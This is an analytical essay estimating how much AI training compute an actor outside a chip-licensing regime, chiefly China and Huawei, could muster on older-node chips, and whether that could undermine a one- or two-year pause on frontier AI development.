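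Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. A chip finished in December 2026 therefore contains memory that CXMT began making in July, when its capacity was still well below 30,000. Because of this delay and the gradual growth in capacity, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is a quarter of what CXMT's year-end capacity would suggest. Low yield also limits supply. South Korean firms began shipping HBM3 memory in 2022, but only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times.

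SemiAnalysis reached a similar result a year earlier using a different method. It expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. It thought Huawei could build more than 5 million if it had enough HBM for all the processor dies China could make. That would be 3.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 17% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

### Weaker chips and the gap in 2028

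Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing it gets from each gigabyte. As CXMT expands, Huawei's weaker chips account for a larger share of that lead. The table excludes Huawei chips that use foreign HBM or non-HBM memory.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
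| Total computing output | about 200× | about 100× |

Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows because it is moving to Rubin and Rubin Ultra, while Huawei's 2028 chips still use a 7nm-class process. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese firms could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

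McGuire also projects a widening gap, although he deliberately uses generous numbers for Huawei. In his high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, while Nvidia's chip output grows by half each year. Huawei's computing output as a percentage of Nvidia's then falls from 5% to 4% to 2%. In his median case, with half as many Huawei chips, it falls to 1% by 2027. McGuire argues for keeping export controls, and this result supports his argument, but Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 lies between his two cases and gives a similar percentage.

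He adds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's 2025 production would leave it below half of Nvidia's computing output in 2027. This is consistent with his other figures, since if 4 million chips give Huawei a 2% share, the 80 million implied by a hundredfold increase would give it 40%.

For a developer training one model, the growth of training runs is a more useful comparison than Nvidia's total output. McGuire puts that growth at 4.2-fold a year since 2018, or about 18-fold over two years. Huawei's output with Chinese HBM grows about eightfold from 2026 to 2028, from roughly 120,000 to just under 1 million H100-equivalents. If the largest runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, a year of Huawei's production will cover a smaller fraction of a frontier run in 2028 than in 2026.

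Memory supply may grow enough by 2030 for logic wafers to become the limit. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Producing that many at the Ascend 950's computing rate per square millimetre and a 37% yield would take 76,000 to 114,000 wafers a month on N+3. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, some of which go to phone chips and other accelerators. Huawei would need better yields, a denser process or many more factories to use all that memory.

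### Dropping back to 14nm or 28nm

An actor short of 7nm wafers could make accelerators on an older process. The next table gives estimates of what it would take to produce 1 million H100-equivalents a year.

| Process | Computing silicon per H100-equivalent, mm² | Assumed yield | Wafers a month | Chip power for the year's output, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 1,600 | 37% | 6,300 | 1.2–1.5 |
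| 14nm class | 6,500–7,200 | 67% | 14,000–16,000 | 2.4 |
| 28nm | 13,000–14,400 | 67% | 28,000–31,000 | 5–8 |

Two methods give similar estimates of the 14nm silicon area needed to match one H100. The first uses Nvidia's 12nm V100, which has a die of about 815 square millimetres. Eight V100s match an H100 in FP16, for a total of about 6,500 square millimetres. The second starts from the Ascend 950, which has 800 square millimetres of computing silicon and runs at about half the H100's rate. Its N+3 process is roughly 4.5 times as dense as TSMC's 16nm process, so matching an H100 with the same circuits at the older node would take about 7,200 square millimetres.

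The 28nm row uses twice the 14nm area and TSMC's stated power figures, and generously assumes that the circuits could run as fast as at 14nm. For N+3, the lower power figure assumes that a full-speed Ascend 950 draws 600 watts, and the higher one is based on the Atlas 350 card, which draws about 600 watts at a lower peak rate. The yields are illustrative. All three rows use dies of 400 square millimetres, and the older processes are given a higher yield because manufacturers have had longer to improve them. If a 14nm line yielded only 37%, it would need about 28,000 wafers a month. About 3,000 would be enough if the simulated 12nm chip in *Defying Moore* performed as claimed.

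The 14nm estimate is about a quarter of the capacity of 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have at 7nm and below in 2026. SMIC would gain nothing by moving those lines to 14nm, because each wafer would provide less than half as much computing. An older process adds to output only if its lines would otherwise sit idle or make something less valuable.

HBM supply would still limit production if the 14nm chips used it. A million H100-equivalents would take 8 million chips as fast as the V100, which would need 128 million gigabytes of HBM at 16 gigabytes each. The Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei comes to about 23 million gigabytes, enough for 180,000 H100-equivalents. A single copy of the 135-billion-parameter model described earlier would also need 135 chips, because each has so little memory.

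Slower chips may not need HBM, though. A chip with the V100's peak rate needs only 0.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to match Nvidia's Blackwell per operation. Huawei's 950PR already gets four times that, 1.6 terabytes per second, from non-HBM memory. The 14nm chip would have less room for on-chip memory, so it would have to fetch data more often, but that difference leaves a lot of margin. CXMT also makes ordinary memory in much larger volumes than HBM. If an actor designed its chips this way, the hardest parts would probably be assembling 8 million packages, more than five times Huawei's output in 2026, and connecting them for training.

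China is short of HBM in 2026, and using cheaper memory would stretch that supply at 7nm as well as at 14nm. Older nodes therefore matter most to an actor with no 7nm process.

### Larger packages and stacked logic

Huawei can also make each chip faster without a newer node by putting more silicon in the package. Chipmakers do this by placing several dies side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon whose fine wiring connects them. Huawei's roadmap to 2028 depends mostly on such packages and larger dies, but Nvidia's packages are growing too. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans packages with 14 times the area of the largest printable die by 2028, up from 5.5 times in 2026.

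Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which splits a block of logic between two dies and joins them face to face with hybrid bonding. This bonds tiny copper pads on the two dies directly, allowing far more connections than the solder bumps in conventional stacks. Some signals then travel a short distance vertically instead of a long distance across the die. Shorter wires use less energy and need fewer circuits to boost the signal.

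The first folded chip is Huawei's 2026 Kirin phone processor. Huawei reports 54% higher density, 41% lower power and a 13% higher peak clock rate, but the power and clock-rate gains are for different settings. Huawei measured the power saving at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, against 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts for the previous chip. The lower clock rate and voltage alone would cut power by 39%, according to the switching-energy formula. Folding may well have allowed the chip to deliver the same performance at these lower settings, but the saving would probably be much smaller at full voltage.

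An Ascend chip is harder to make as a two-die stack than a phone chip because its dies are larger. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a phone die of 137 square millimetres, so both dies would work in about half of all stacks. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and only about 1% of stacks would have two working dies. Testing dies first and bonding only those that pass would avoid most of the added loss from stacking, but 88% of the dies would still be wasted.

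Heat is the other obstacle to stacking. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator draws hundreds, and heat from one layer has to pass through the other to reach the cooler. The Atlas 350 card uses about 600 watts for 800 square millimetres of computing silicon, or 0.75 watts per square millimetre. If Huawei stacked the same silicon in two layers, halving the area, the heat per square millimetre would double. Huawei could lower the clock rate and voltage, as it did with the phone chip, but it would lose some of the speed it gained from stacking.

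Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in its phone chips for several generations before the first folded Ascend, the 990, arrives in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation will reportedly use stacked logic in 2028, on a 1.6nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, nearly four times the density of Huawei's unfolded chips that year.

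Neither larger packages nor stacking gets many more transistors from a wafer. A folded chip with two layers uses as much silicon as two flat dies, and more if the stack has a lower yield. The transistors are still 7nm-class, so the only energy saved is in the wiring. Both methods reduce the number of separate chips in a training run, which helps with networking and failures, but they do little to increase the total computing power a country can produce.

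### Chips already in China

An actor outside a hardware-licensing regime would also have the chips it already owned. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.8 million), about 14% of the world total. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, is nearly the same, but ChinaTalk claims only to be within a factor of ten.

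Legal imports account for about 460,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of them from 1.5 million H20s, a weakened Nvidia chip. Smuggled chips add about 140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025. Chinese-made chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies use over the internet account for the remaining 1.9 million, roughly.

The Hindustan Times reports similar estimates from IFP, which puts remote access at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at another fifth, compared with ChinaTalk's 16%. If a quarter of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents are accessed remotely, about 2.1 million are physically in China, and roughly 1.2 million of those are domestic designs.

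That is slightly more than the 1.9 million needed, at 30% utilisation, for the run ten times larger than Grok 4. But the chips belong to many companies, come in several incompatible kinds and are mostly busy with other work. A government could gather some of them for one training run, but probably far from all.

### The US controls of late 2026

The United States moved to cut off the remote share with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

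The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could do 0.5% of the Grok 4 computation in 100 days. The rule combines the totals of data centres that share work, and it can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

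The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Under the same rule, a foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. This should make it harder for Huawei to buy TSMC dies through another company, as it did through Sophgo.

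None of this reduces what SMIC and CXMT can make. The new rule pushes Chinese developers towards domestic chips. According to the Hindustan Times, Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, and Tencent expects slower training and delayed updates. The investment bank UBS estimates that Chinese firms could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share also rises when imports fall, so the increase does not necessarily mean much more computing.

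China has itself turned down one large source of extra chips. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, but Beijing has in effect blocked imports to encourage companies to buy domestic alternatives. McGuire considered a scenario where China bought 3 million H200s in 2026. Each has the same peak rate as an H100, so the purchase would have more than doubled the stock that ChinaTalk estimates. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could still let them in if the shortage became severe.

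## Longer training runs and better algorithms

A developer who can't get enough chips can run the available ones for longer. In the Grok 4 example, a training run that takes 100 days on 247,000 7nm-class chips would take 11 months on about 74,000. Site power would fall from 468 MW to about 140 MW, although total energy use would stay the same. But other developers keep finding better methods, so a model that takes years to train may be outdated by the time it is released.

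### The longest useful run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derived a limit on how long a run is worth continuing. They consider a developer who wants as much useful computation as possible by a fixed date, T, and has to choose a starting date, S. A later start gives the developer better chips and algorithms but less time to use them. Suppose the value of a day's computing grows at a rate of g a year, and the developer keeps the same chips and methods from start to finish. Then

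useful computation = constant × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

If the run lasts L years, delaying the start by a day makes every remaining day more productive by a fraction g ÷ 365, but it also removes a fraction 1 ÷ (365 × L) of the run. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two balance when

L = 1 ÷ g

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Threefold progress a year gives g = ln 3, or 1.10, and a limit of 0.91 years.

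| What improves while the developer waits | Growth per year | g | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, low estimate | 2× | 0.69 | 17 months |
| Algorithms, central estimate | 3× | 1.10 | 11 months |
| Algorithms, high estimate | 6× | 1.79 | 7 months |
| Hardware only | 1.34× | 0.29 | 3.4 years |
| Algorithms (3×) and hardware (1.35×) | 4.05× | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

Algorithmic progress here means the factor by which the computation needed for a given result falls each year. The three estimates are Epoch AI's median and the ends of its confidence interval. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had only a measurement from computer vision, which showed a 44-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. Combined with hardware progress, that gave a limit on training length of 1.2 years. Epoch AI later revised the limit to 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2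 months.

In the original analysis, a developer whose budget rises every year has another reason to wait, which cuts the limit to 6.5 months. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer spends the extra money on new chips during the run but can't change the algorithm. The limit is then 10.2 months.

Leading developers are already approaching these limits. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and expects them to reach 8.6 months around May 2027. That trend implies that the leaders' runs lasted about six months in May 2026, so an outsider who trained for 11 months would gain less than a factor of two in training time.

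Running moderately past the limit wastes little computation. If algorithms improve threefold a year, an 18-month run delivers 86% as much useful computation as an 11-month run on the same number of chips that ends on the same day. A 33-month run delivers only about 40%. An outsider with a third of the leaders' computing power could train for 18 months instead of six without wasting much of it, but if both runs ended on the same day, its model would use methods a year older than theirs.

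### Longer runs during a pause

The 11-month limit applies if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If a pause at the leading companies slowed the progress available to an outsider to 1.5-fold a year, the limit would rise to 2.5 years. With no progress, g would be zero and the outsider would gain nothing by waiting, so it would do best to start at once and train until the pause ended.

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't really work to fixed deadlines, but argue that those who train for too long will lose to rivals who timed their runs better. A pause also removes much of this competitive pressure behind the limit, because rivals who have stopped training can't overtake anyone.

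Long runs are especially useful to a developer whose chips arrive gradually. At Huawei's 2026 output of training-capable chips, a developer would need almost four years to stockpile enough for the 100-day run ten times larger than Grok 4. If it instead used each chip as it arrived, total compute would grow with the square of the time, and the run would finish in about 17 months. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one developer gets every chip and can keep enlarging the cluster without losing utilisation. However, Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort.

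Changing the algorithm during a run is harder. The model's architecture is largely fixed at the start, and a better one discovered six months later may not work with the parameters already trained. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* objects that developers routinely save their progress and can resume with improved learning methods. This is true of some improvements, such as better data or a better rule for updating the parameters, so long runs are less wasteful than the formula implies.

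Reliability is another constraint, since interruptions increase with both the length of the run and the number of chips. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of Meta's language model OPT, whose engineers could not train on 128 servers for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual attention. A long run also commits the developer to one design, so if the developer discovers a mistake after a year, much of that year's electricity and chip time is wasted.

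A long training run also keeps chips from running experiments for the next model or serving users. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post, tests the model of training length against real runs. A reply to the post defends an upper bound of about a year, but concedes that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A government that wanted one powerful model for its own use would care much less about market share.

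### Converting a shortfall into delay

Suppose an outsider has added all the chips, electricity and time it can and still has k times less useful computation than a model requires. It can wait for progress to close the gap. If progress multiplies the value of its computing by e^g each year, closing the gap takes

delay = ln(k) ÷ g

An energy penalty of 3 becomes a shortfall of 3 only if the outsider has the same amount of electricity as its rival. If the outsider can triple its electricity and buy enough chips, it faces no delay.

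| Source of progress | Growth per year | Delay for k = 3 | Delay for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.34× | 3.8 years | 7.9 years |
| Algorithms, slowed | 1.5× | 2.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Algorithms, central estimate | 3× | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| Algorithms, high estimate | 6× | 7 months | 15 months |
| Algorithms (3×) and larger runs (4.2×) | 12.6× | 5 months | 11 months |

The last row uses McGuire's figure for the growth of training runs, and it measures something different from the other rows. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now, so g is the leaders' past growth, including the part that came from spending more on ever larger runs. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach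 the leaders' current level, so g is the follower's own future growth.

A follower with a tenfold shortfall may be only 11 months behind, because the leaders advanced so quickly. But if it can't enlarge its own runs and has to rely on algorithms improving threefold a year, it needs 2.1 years to make the same tenfold gain. An actor limited to a few older-node factories is probably closer to the second case.

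ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates how much later China's installed computing would reach a given level because of the November 2026 rule on rented chips. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Rented clusters provide about a third of that computing, and each 10 percentage points that the rule actually stops would add a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028.

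ChinaTalk cautions that this measures computing, not model quality. A follower can copy methods and learn from the leaders' models or steal them, so its models are likely to be less far behind than its hardware is.

### Algorithmic research with few chips

The delay also depends on whether an outsider can keep improving its algorithms at close to the leaders' pace. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that China's AI industry emphasises efficient models partly because it lacks large-scale computing and capital. DeepSeek's inventions include MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that needs less computing.

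Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's earlier o1. A follower also knows that a method works before spending money to develop it. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

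But research itself takes a lot of computing. According to Epoch AI, experiments account for most of the leading labs' computing budgets. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can learn from others' published work. A developer who commits every available chip to an 11-month run has none left for this research, so an outsider can't get the full benefit of both longer runs and better algorithms.

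Many of the largest gains have also come from companies with a lot of computing power. Epoch AI cites modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which came from Google and OpenAI. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the Transformer's advantage as growing with the size of the training run. It suggests that a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against training data took years to appear partly because it made little difference until runs were huge. A researcher with small clusters could easily miss both improvements, and would gain less from them.

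*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated how much of the improvement in language models came from better algorithms and how much from more computation. Algorithms improved quickly, but the increase in computation contributed more. The benchmark data are noisy, and the study predates reasoning models.

Epoch AI doubts that a lab with a tenth of the computing power can invent better algorithms than the leaders, because the leaders have more chips for experiments and pay more for researchers. No source measures how fast an isolated outsider improves its algorithms, but I expect the rate to be well below the threefold estimate for the whole field, because that estimate includes what the large labs discover at scale and what the rest of the field learns from them.

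A lagging developer that only wants to match today's best models benefits as much from copying an algorithm as from inventing one. Keeping up with the leading developers is harder, because they can use the same algorithm. Epoch AI points out that if an improvement helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap between them remains tenfold.

### A sixteenfold gap and a six-month lag

China trails the United States in AI by less than the gap in their computing power would imply. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in October 2026 that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. *United States vs China* (Live Trading News, 2026) reports that IFP used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, and found that a gap of this size implied a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead was about 6.5 months, and IFP attributed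 the difference to distillation.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that the 6.5-month gap is backward-looking, meaning that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did 6.5 months earlier. Epoch AI finds a similar average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Under the delay formula, a sixteenfold gap equals a 13-month lag if the leaders' useful computation grows about 13-fold a year. This is close to the 12.6-fold growth in the last row of the delay table, so IFP's conversion looks reasonable. At the same rate, a 6.5-month lag corresponds to a fourfold gap, so distillation and any other help would have the same effect as four times the computation.

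An earlier IFP paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026), gave a tenfold computing advantage and a lead of about eight months, and cited an industry estimate that countering distillation would add another seven months. A tenfold gap worth 15 months implies growth of only 6.3-fold a year, about half the October rate. The conversion from computing to months is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, even between two analyses from the same institute.

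Distillation here means training one model on outputs obtained by prompting another, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. She cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on that much text takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of GLM-5's pretraining. Even a large penalty for using older-process chips would hardly matter for a training run this small.

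The student model still has to be capable enough to learn from the larger one. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%. Distillation can't replace large-scale pretraining, and Epoch AI adds that developers probably still need their own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

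Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. This is consistent with the factor of four implied by IFP's numbers, but neither result isolates the effect of distillation. Published research, employees who change jobs and models tuned to do well on benchmarks could all make the lag look shorter than expected from the computing gap. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to its architecture.

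Forecasts of how far Chinese labs would lag without distillation vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six now. Anthropic thinks that stopping distillation and closing gaps in export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and has a commercial interest in both measures.

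A more serious problem with using China as a guide to older-node training is that its best models probably weren't trained on older-node chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Fist and colleagues report that the White House asserted Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand, while China's embassy called such accusations unfounded. The 6.5-month lag is that of a country with many domestic chips and access to some of the best foreign ones.

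Without those foreign chips, the computing gap would be much larger. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated a US advantage of 21 to 49 times in AI computing produced in 2026 if China received no exports or smuggled chips. Fist and colleagues put the production advantage at 50 to 100 times. At the growth rate implied by IFP's October analysis, a gap of 21 to 100 times would put China 14 to 22 months behind, not counting any help from distillation.

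Early reports from the Chinese labs also suggest delays. Lin quotes a source familiar with Moonshot who expects the time between major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if the company loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule in November 2026, and one source expected the new restrictions to delay it until 2027 or later.

If the leaders paused, distillation would gradually stop helping. An outsider could keep distilling from existing models, and anyone who had downloaded an open model could keep using it as a teacher. But no stronger teachers would appear, and companies could withdraw access to the models they host. Once distilling from existing models brought no further gains, progress would depend on the outsider's own research and computation, and the full older-node penalty would apply to every new run.

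## What the penalty means for a hardware-licensing regime

While licensed chips run as usual, a developer outside the regime who depends on older nodes falls further behind every year. If the regime stops signing licences and 90–99% of licensed computing shuts down, that developer could have as much working hardware as everyone else combined.

### While licensed chips keep running

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei adds about 4 units of computing in 2026 for every 100 that Nvidia adds. These units are H100-equivalents, which already account for the Ascend's lower speed, so dividing by the older-node penalty would count that weakness twice. The energy penalty, a factor of 3 to 10, raises electricity use and costs for anyone training outside the regime. Only the utilisation losses, a factor of 1.1 to 2.1, reduce the 4 units further, to between about 2 and 3.5.

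Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Huawei's production nearly doubles in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million, but its share will still fall if the world total keeps growing at that pace. As long as the licences are renewed, anyone who can buy licensed chips has little reason to stay outside the licensing regime.

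### How large the outsider becomes in a pause

Buterin's pause would cut available computing by 90–99% for one or two years. At 2026 production levels, that would leave 1 to 10 of Nvidia's 100 units. Huawei's chips have no lock, so its full 4 units would still be available, or 0.4 to 4 times what Nvidia had left.

A licence also switches off chips that people already own, so existing stocks matter more than a year's production. The world had over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Nvidia's 2026 production alone would bring the stock to about 40 million. A 90% cut would then leave about 4 million running, and a 99% cut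 about 400,000.

| Outside computing | H100-equivalents | Relative to what a 90% cut leaves | Relative to what a 99% cut leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of Huawei's output | 880,000 | 0.2× | 2× |
| Chinese-designed chips in China | 1.2 million | 0.3× | 3× |
| All AI chips in China | 2.1 million | 0.5× | 5× |

The last two rows rest on ChinaTalk's count, which is uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects computing capacity by region, offers a rough check. Using Epoch AI's data, it puts China's share of world AI computing at about 11%, measured in gigawatts. Inefficient chips use a larger share of the power than they supply of the computing. If all of China's chips were as inefficient relative to everyone else's as Horinger's are relative to those at Colossus 2, 11% of the power would supply only about 5% of the computing. A share of 5–11% of the January stock is 0.7–2.2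 million H100-equivalents, which is consistent with the table.

The outsider would also keep building during the pause, while new licensed chips stayed off. Two more years at Huawei's 2026 rate would raise the figure in the last row to about 3.9 million, roughly what would remain after a 90% cut. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is about to run out, so it could sustain that rate only if Chinese memory replaced it.

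The comparison also depends on how concentrated the computing is. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A pause would shut down most of it. Buterin exempts consumer hardware, so much of the remaining 1–10% could be laptops and gaming computers, which are no use for a large training run. An outsider with a smaller total could therefore have the largest usable cluster in the world. But China's chips belong to many companies too. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their computing more than any American lab does, which is difficult when they compete so vigorously.

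However, an outsider doesn't train any faster when its rivals stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The next table shows how long three stocks of chips would take to complete training runs of different sizes at 30% utilisation, if the outsider could use each stock as a single cluster.

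| Outside cluster | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents | 8 months | 6.5 years | 65 years |
| Huawei's 2026 output of training-capable chips, 500,000 | 39 days | 13 months | 11 years |
| All AI chips in China, 2.1 million | 9 days | 3 months | 2.5 years |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about half of its computing for research and training. The middle row is less than a third of that total. It is still a lot of computing, since Epoch AI estimates that a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

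### Three kinds of outsider

| Outsider | Chips | Power | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state with its own chip factories | Main limit, especially memory | Enough | Enough | A year or more for the largest runs |
| Smaller state | Main limit, unless it holds unlocked chips | Enough in some countries | Enough in rich countries | A decade or more to build a chip industry |
| Company or private group | A few thousand to tens of thousands of old chips | Hard to hide beyond about 10 MW | Main limit for most groups | Too short to make up for so few chips |

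A large state with its own chip factories could bear the penalty. Ascend 950DTs equal to 500,000 H100s would cost about $20 billion at the price Epoch AI assumes, well below the estimated cost of Colossus 2. They would draw 1 to 2 GW, judging by Huawei's existing and planned buildings at Horinger, which is a tiny part of China's electricity supply. But a state like this can't quickly buy more high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many chips it can make and therefore the size of its training runs. It has to make up the difference by training for longer.

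Some smaller states will have enough electricity to train a frontier model on 7nm chips. The 7nm version of the Grok 4 run needs less than 0.5 GW, and Europe 2031 lists announced data centres totalling 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, 5 GW in India and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. But these plans generally depend on foreign chips, and countries outside an agreement would struggle to import either the chips or the machines to make them. South Korea, with 4 GW of announced projects, is an exception because Samsung and SK Hynix make chips and memory there, although their most advanced factories need ASML's machines.

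For a smaller state, unlocked leading-edge chips already in the country matter more than older nodes. The Malaysian site with an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents could finish the Grok 4 run in about 52 days at 40% utilisation. A government that seized the site could use its chips throughout a pause unless they had a working lock, in which case the government would have to start almost from nothing. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world had dismantled its AI chips and their supply chain.

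A private group could manage only a much smaller run. With 10 MW for computing, it could operate about 19,000 second-hand V100s. At $2,900 each, the most they are worth under the earlier cost estimate, the chips would cost about $55 million. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they would do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or a little over 1% of the Grok 4 run. Matching the Grok 4 run would take billions of dollars, more than 1.5 million chips and a site drawing about a gigawatt. A large company might have the money, but it would also need a government willing to let it build and run the site.

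### Would the penalty last through a two-year pause?

The case for relying on the penalty is that a pause needs to work for only a year or two, and an outsider can't build a new chip industry in that time. The argument is persuasive for smaller states and private groups, but less so for China.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries would last until the next-closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. The six-month estimate looks too low, because it is close to the time Chinese models have taken to match earlier leading models, and a developer with fewer chips might take longer to close the same gap.

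The delay formula gives a better estimate. China's 6.5-month lag corresponds to a fourfold gap in useful computation. One year of Huawei's output would raise China's stock from 2.1 million to about 3 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 1.4. If the algorithms available to China also improved by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year, China would close the fourfold gap in 11 to 22 months.

That assumes Chinese developers keep getting the same benefit from distillation. Without it, they would have to close a gap closer to the full sixteenfold difference in training compute, which would take 1.9 to 3.7 years. Losing access to rented foreign chips would add to the delay. On these numbers, China would probably not catch up during a one-year pause but could well catch up during a two-year one.

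Supporters can reply that the outsider would only have reached the point where the others stopped, and that even this delay would give governments and researchers extra time. But nobody knows how much further a developer would have to go before its model became dangerous. Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too short to solve the safety problems they worry about, so in their view the older-node penalty provides far too little time.

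### Does a pause reward staying outside?

A country that stays outside a pause gains relative to the others simply because they have stopped. Huawei's 4 units of production, a small fraction of Nvidia's 100, would rival everything still running. A pause could also improve the outsider's chips, as Epoch AI suggests might happen under export controls. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips would move more of their work to Huawei's Ascend chips, which would expose faults in the hardware and software. Huawei would fix the faults and learn what its next chips need, and the better chips would then attract more work.

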